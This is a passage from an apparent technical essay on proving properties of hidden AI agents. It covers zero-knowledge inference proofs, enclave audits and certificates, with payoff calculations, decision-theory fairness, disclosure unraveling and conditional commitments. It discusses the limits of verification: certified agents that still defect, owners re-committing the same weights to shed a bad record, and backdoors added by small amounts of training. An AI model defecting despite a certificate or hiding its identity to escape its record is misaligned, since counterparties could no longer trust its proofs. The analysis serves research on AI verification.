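Attacking an enclave may cost far more than a dishonest agent could gain from a £10 purchase, but if £100 million is at stake, B should expect someone to try. B could ask for a zero-knowledge proof of the one rule that protects its money and accept an enclave audit for broader questions, such as how A handles its data.

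### How close each method is to use

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, provides a scale for comparing such methods. The paper, dated September 2026, covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and rates each by how ready it is:

- "Currently deployable" means that a major provider already has the underlying technology in production.
- "Near-term" means that the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling.
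- "Requires R&D" means that key components are missing and may take five to ten years.
- "Speculative" means that the idea exists only in academic work.

The hardware for enclave audits meets the first definition, since cloud companies already rent it out. The language-model auditor is less mature.

Not long ago, "requires R&D" would have been a reasonable rating for zero-knowledge proofs of inference. *VET Your Agent* (2025) considered cryptographic proofs more suitable for tools and small models than for language models with billions of parameters. FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles a model with 400 billion parameters, so it is closer to "near-term" by Ansari's definitions. It is not yet "currently deployable" because it is a research prototype and still can't prove ordinary floating-point replies under its strict rule. Proofs about everything a model of that size might do still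 lack key components.

Faster proofs also wouldn't help with the agents many companies use today, which send their questions to a model on someone else's server. *VET Your Agent* found cryptographic proofs, enclaves and repeated execution each insufficient for these agents. An enclave can attest the agent's own program, but the company running the remote model has to supply evidence about the model.

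Ansari found that 15 of the 20 methods already had commercial technology behind them, but only on the assumption that the provider is cooperative and users have limited skills. None of the methods was adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Such a provider could have physical access to the machines running the enclaves and legal power over the companies that make the chips.

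## The cases compared: what proofs change in the payoffs

Agent B can ask for any of six kinds of evidence before it plays agent A, whose code or model is secret. Every case in the table except the enclave audit also relies on cryptographic assumptions.

| Case | Statement proved | Inputs covered | Who chooses the predicate | What else needs trust | What leaks | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
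| Encrypted code inspection | B's check outputs 1 on A's code | Whatever the check covers | B, in private | That A acts through the inspected code | One bit of B's choice per run | None, only a design |
| FlashProve | The committed model chose this token | One | Nobody, since the statement is fixed | The fast verifier's code | Architecture, and perhaps something about the weights through timing | 400 billion parameters |
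| Certified test score | The model got a stated share of answers right | The test questions | The provider or an auditor | Whoever drew the questions | The answers, or only the score | About 1 million parameters |
| FairProof | Similar customers get the same decision | All inputs near one customer's | Whoever defines "similar" | That every customer faces the same model | The length of the search | Ten hidden neurons |
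| Kaizen and ZKBoost | The weights came from a stated procedure and committed data | None directly | Whoever specifies the procedure | The source of the data | The procedure | 10 million parameters; 100 decision trees |
| Enclave audit | A language model approved the code | Whatever the auditor considers | Both sides, by agreeing on the auditor | The chip, its host and the auditor's judgement | A verdict and a hash, or all the code if the enclave fails | The code behind 21 papers, in an emulated enclave |

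The test-score row describes the 2024 system by South and colleagues. FlashProve's proofs could certify scores for far larger models. PANDA handles larger networks than FairProof but does not yet hide the weights. None of these systems can prove how a model with billions of parameters will behave in every game it might play.

### When a certificate is worth its cost

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let R = 3 be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P = 1 the payoff for mutual defection, and S = 0 the payoff for cooperating with a defector. B can stay out of the certificate scheme and get P. Or it can join, which means proving its own predicate, checking A's proof and cooperating if that proof is valid. Let c be the cost of all this, and ε the probability that a certified agent defects anyway. Joining is better if

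    (1 − ε)R + εS − c > P

which is the same as

    ε < (R − P − c) / (R − S)

With c = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5/3, so B should join if fewer than half of certified agents defect. Even a mediocre certificate would meet this requirement.

The requirement quickly becomes stricter as B's loss from a betrayal grows. The last two columns below show how many test games without a defection would support a low enough ε under the 3/n rule, and how long one H100 would take to prove those games at FlashProve's speed.

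| S | Joining pays if ε is below | Test games needed | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 6 | Under a minute |
| −100 | 1 in 69 | About 200 | Half an hour |
| −10,000 | 1 in 6,700 | About 20,000 | Two days |
| −1,000,000 | 1 in 670,000 | About 2 million | Seven months |

The limit on ε tightens when the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain, not when all the payoffs grow in proportion. If every payoff were 1,000 times larger, with R = 3,000, P = 1,000 and S = 0, the limit would rise to almost two thirds, because the cost of the proof would hardly matter. But a deal that earns B £1 million if it works and costs B £100 million if A cheats requires ε below about 1%, even if proofs are free.

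The cost c depends on how often B can reuse a proof. Suppose a property certificate costs 100 and lasts for m games, and the proof of inference for each move costs 0.1. The cost per game is then 100/m + 0.1, or 0.5 when m is 250. An agent that retrains its model every week may never play that many games on one certificate. Downloading data adds to the cost too. According to Help Net Security, a FlashProve client downloads a 6.5 MB commitment as well as a proof for each request, so an agent that met 1,000 different models would download 6.5 GB of commitments in addition to the proofs.

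B also needs other agents to have joined. If a share q of agents hold certificates, and B pays 0.5 before it knows whom it will meet, joining pays if

    q × ((1 − ε)R + εS − P) > 0.5

With ε = 0.1 and the original payoffs, q must exceed 29%. Below that share, each agent does better by staying out, although all would gain if everyone joined. A large company or a regulator might have to get enough agents to join before the scheme could grow on its own.

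### Certified agents that defect

So far ε has been a fixed number, but an agent's owner can choose whether its agent defects. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5. If certified agents meet at random, and a share ε of them are defectors, the average payoffs are

    certified cooperator:   3(1 − ε) − 0.5
    certified defector:     5(1 − ε) + 1ε − 0.5

At ε = 0.2 the cooperator gets 1.9 and the defector gets 3.7. The defector is ahead by 2 − ε at every value of ε. If owners copy whichever strategy earns most, the share of defectors will grow until it passes one half, and then no owner has a reason to honour the certificates. A scheme that begins with mostly honest members can fail this way without anybody forging a proof.

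The scheme works only if the property φ excludes the defector. Test scores don't exclude it, and neither do proofs of training on their own. A proof of inference shows that the committed model chose to defect, but this helps a third party holding the stakes only if the rules let it punish defection. A code audit might exclude the defector, unless a large neural network makes the decision.

Two predicates do exclude it, if B also gets proof that the certified program made the move. One is a bound, like PANDA's, on the score for defecting across a range of games that includes B's. The other is a fixed rule, wrapped around the network, that plays C against every certified opponent.

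The rule must be conditional, because if A proved that it always cooperates, B could defect and get a payoff of 5. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the general point that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A's certificate has to prove that A cooperates when B is certified, and leave A free to defect when B isn't.

### Fair decision problems

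Decision theorists have a related dispute about whether a game's payoffs should depend on what agents do or on how they decide. It began with Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which always holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Under causal decision theory, the player considers only what the choice can cause. The choice can't change what is in the closed box, so the player takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the closed box empty.

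*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent instead ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer, including in the predictor's forecast. An agent that reasons this way takes one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000.

Defenders of causal decision theory replied that Newcomb's problem punishes rational players. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem is fair, in the sense that the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand. The predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. A mind reader who paid $1,000,000 to followers of a particular decision theory would be running an unfair game, and success in it would not show which theory makes better decisions.

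The clique program creates an unfair game in this sense. A copy with an extra space makes the same moves as the original and gets a different payoff. A property-keyed payoff may or may not be fairer, depending on what its predicate describes:

- Behavior: the token in a FlashProve proof, a test score, and FairProof's region of equal decisions.
- Construction: the training procedure and data in Kaizen and ZKBoost.
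- Either: the encrypted inspection and the enclave audit, where the checker reads the construction but may be asked about the behavior.

The case of a fixed rule around a network counts as a proof about behavior. The proof examines how the program is built, but any program that cooperates with every certified opponent satisfies the predicate, however it is built.

A game can still be unfair when B's rule uses a behavioral predicate, because Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness requires the payoff to depend on behavior in the same dilemma. If B cooperates only with models that score 95% on a medical exam, A's payoff depends on how it answers medical questions. B might have good reasons for this rule, but the game is not fair by this definition. It would be fair if the predicate were about A's move in the game with B.

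### How a predicate can punish a decision theory

Suppose agents cooperate only with agents that can prove the predicate "never pays extortion", which describes behavior and doesn't mention decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. Once the program is running, a causal decision theorist compares the two losses and pays. A functional decision theorist refuses and is rarely threatened, because the blackmailer can predict the refusal.

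The causal agent therefore fails the predicate and gets 1 instead of 3 in games unrelated to blackmail, even if it would have cooperated in all of them. Its owner can fix this by adding a rule that refuses every demand. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal agent would pay for the chance to bind itself in advance. Such a rule doesn't help if the predicate is "decides by functional decision theory", because the agent would have to change how it reasons, not just what it does.

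The functional agent can also fail the extortion predicate. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability e, a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. Refusing is cheaper only when e is below 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but their own figures imply that they meant 0.11%.) If the error rate is above 0.1%, the functional agent pays and, like the causal agent, loses the certificate.

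Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, and they describe a game that causes trouble for their informal one. The game punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a stored copy of a functional agent. The payoff depends only on choices, but a functional agent always loses, while agents with other theories might win. A certificate can single out a model in the same way. "Disagrees with model M on at least 10 of these 100 questions" is a statement about behavior, but it excludes M and every exact copy of it.

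People also disagree about what counts as behavior. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the functional agent sees the $1,000 and the $1,000,000 and leaves the $1,000 behind. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents with this policy are the ones who find the large box full. The payoff then depends on what an agent would do in situations it may never face, as does a payoff conditional on a proof about all inputs. Someone who counts only actual moves as behavior would say that both payoffs reward an agent for how it is built.

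The theory has few supporters among academic philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his referee's report on the paper to explain this lack of support and why he thinks the theory is wrong. But the distinction between rewarding conduct and rewarding a method of reasoning doesn't depend on the theory, and is useful to anyone choosing a predicate.

### A penalty for size

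Even under a perfectly fair predicate, two agents with the same behavior can fare differently, because proving may reduce one agent's payoff more than the other's. Suppose a small program and a large language model would both cooperate with B in every game. If proving lowers the small program's payoff by 0.01, it earns 2.99 by joining. If proving lowers the language model's payoff by 2.5, it would earn only 0.5 by joining, so it stays out and gets 1.

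FlashProve's overhead of up to 94 times gives a rough threshold for when a proof is worth its cost. An agent certain of mutual cooperation gains 2 by joining, so at the maximum overhead it benefits only if running the model costs less than 2/94, or about 0.02, which is 0.7% of the payoff of 3. Meeting this threshold is no obstacle for a £100 million deal, but it might be for a purchase of a few pence.

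The owner of a large network may be unable to prove that a property holds for all inputs. A rule that rewards only agents with such proofs therefore favours small models and models designed to make such proofs easy. This could usefully encourage developers to put simple, checkable rules around large networks, but it could also exclude models that are more capable and equally trustworthy.

### What silence reveals

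An agent also reveals information by declining to prove a predicate. In 1981 the economists Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of the unraveling argument, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises for companies. The company with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that the silent companies are not the best, so the second-best company discloses, and so on.

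With agents, suppose five owners know that their models cooperate in 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of games, and each wants B's estimate of its own model to be as high as possible. If all are silent, B's estimate for each is the average, 60%. The owner of the 100% model gains 40 points by proving its rate. The average of the rest is then 50%, so the owner of the 80% model gains 30 points by doing the same. The owners of the 60% and 40% models follow for the same reason, as the average of the rest falls to 40% and then 30%. Only the owner of the 20% model stays silent, and B can infer that model's rate from the silence. B therefore learns all five rates, even though every proof was voluntary and revealed only one number.

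This process stops partway if proofs are costly. If a proof costs each owner the equivalent of 25 points, the owners of the 100% and 80% models still gain by proving their rates. The 60% model's owner would gain only 20 points before the cost, so they stay silent, as do the owners of the two lower models, and B estimates 40% for all three. At a cost of 15 points, the 60% model's owner also proves its rate, leaving two silent. As proofs become cheaper, B learns more of the remaining rates, starting with the highest.

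Silence also reveals less if B doesn't know who can make a proof. Suppose proofs are free, but half the models at each level have an architecture that no proof system supports. The owners of provable 40% and 20% models can now stay silent along with the owners of unsupported models, and B's estimate for a silent model is about 51%. Large language models are in a similar position today. When a company does not prove how its 400-billion-parameter model behaves in every game, B learns almost nothing, since no company can. Once one company does, the others' silence will start to count against them.

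*Silence is Safest* concerns another exception, in which the sender doesn't know what the audience prefers. A proof that A never lowers its price would please A's investors but put off its customers. If A can't tell which group is asking, it may prefer to say nothing, and its silence is then weak evidence about its pricing.

Many companies have had to choose between saying nothing and disclosing far too much. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a lawsuit by TargetSmart, a political data firm. According to its complaint, TargetSmart showed its code and client information to an investment firm that was considering a deal. The investment firm turned out to represent TargetSmart's main competitor and allegedly passed the information on, despite a confidentiality agreement. A zero-knowledge proof of the relevant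 facts would have kept the code secret. But once such proofs are routine, investors will expect them, and a firm that refuses to provide one will look as if it tried and failed.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

A proof can also hurt an agent when the other side uses it to drive a harder bargain. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over a territory. Country 1 offers a division without knowing whether country 2's army is strong, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Country 2 could let inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

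For example, suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak, and each side's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the territory's value. A strong country 2 then expects 0.7 from fighting and a weak one expects 0.1. Country 1 can offer 0.7, which either type would accept, and keep 0.3, or it can offer 0.1, which only a weak country 2 would accept. The low offer gives country 1 0.9 if country 2 is weak and an expected 0.1 from war if it is strong, an average of 0.5 if country 1 thinks both equally likely. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and country 2 fights if it is strong.

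A zero-knowledge proof could show that the army is strong without revealing the weak point. Country 1 would then offer exactly 0.7 and avoid the war. But country 2 expected 0.7 from fighting anyway, so country 1 gets all the gain from avoiding war, and country 2 has no reason to make the proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this, in which the receiver would use what it learns to give the sender the least it would accept. In some equilibria the sender is worse off than if it could disclose nothing.

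DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a commitment device that determines what the player will do and whether it will reveal its private information, depending on the other player's device. Country 2 could submit a device that reveals its strength only if country 1's device commits country 1 to offering a strong opponent 0.8 and leaving the weak point alone. Both countries then gain, with country 1 keeping 0.2 from a strong opponent instead of the 0.1 it would expect from war.

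They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player, given what it knows, at least what it could secure while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome. In the proof, however, each device works only with the exact devices it expects, so it is a clique program with secrets. They therefore also constructed a program that runs the others' programs to see whether they would disclose and play their part. To avoid an endless loop, all copies of the program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability h, using a shared random signal. A player that deviates can gain at most

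    u × (1/(1 − h)² − 1)

where u is the highest payoff in the game. With u = 5 and h = 1%, that is about 0.10. This small loss is the price of judging programs by what they do, since a strict match of devices would have no such gap.

These programs read each other's source code, which could expose the private information they are supposed to protect. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* criticises conditional commitments for this reason, and adds that different developers' devices may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box, much as Hanson proposed. With a property certificate, each agent could instead prove that its hidden device follows the agreed rule, and the devices would exchange private facts only after both proofs had passed.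 The agents would still need to agree on the rule, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

### What knowing the model adds

A certificate proves to B that one predicate is true of A's model. If B instead knows exactly which model A runs, everything anyone has learned about that model applies: published tests, accidents, user complaints, and behaviors that no one thought to write down as a predicate. If researchers later find a new kind of failure, they can test a public model for it the same day. With a hidden model, B has to ask the owner for another proof, and the owner may refuse.

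When the weights are public, B can run the model on the game they are about to play. If A runs an integer version of the model without random choices, and B knows the whole input, B will see the exact move in advance. Test scores could not give B that guarantee for one unusual game worth £100 million. But the input may include private instructions or earlier messages that B hasn't seen, and A would still have to prove that the public model made the real move.

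Proving identity also lets agents recognize a model they have dealt with before. If a certified model cheats B through some gap in φ, B can refuse to deal with that commitment again. But the owner can make a new hiding commitment to the same weights and prove φ again, and B can't tell that it is the same model. To prevent this, the scheme would have to require a permanent identifier for each model or owner, which would reveal part of what the commitment was designed to hide.

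A model's identity can matter even when the model is unknown. Bamberger and colleagues discuss proving the identity of a government's algorithm separately from proving its characteristics. A citizen who knows only that the agency applied the same committed rule to everyone has some protection against an official's whim, whether or not the rule is good. Infobae reports a similar use for FlashProve, proving that a particular model carried out a security analysis. The reader of the analysis wants a model with a good record of finding flaws, and that record contains much more information than any predicate the provider could prove.

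A week of extra training changes a model's file, which immediately ends the clique program's match, but most of what people knew about the model is probably still true. It is hard to judge how much, because even a small amount of training can add a backdoor. A proof that the new weights came from the old ones by a stated update would help B decide how much to rely on the old record.

An owner can also let B use what is known about a model without naming it. Suppose B has studied 20 public models and trusts all of them. A could prove in zero knowledge that its committed weights equal one of the 20 files, without revealing which. B can then rely on whatever the 20 have in common, including properties it could never have written as a formula. But because B doesn't know which model A is, it would have to run all 20 on their game and cooperate only if every one of them did.
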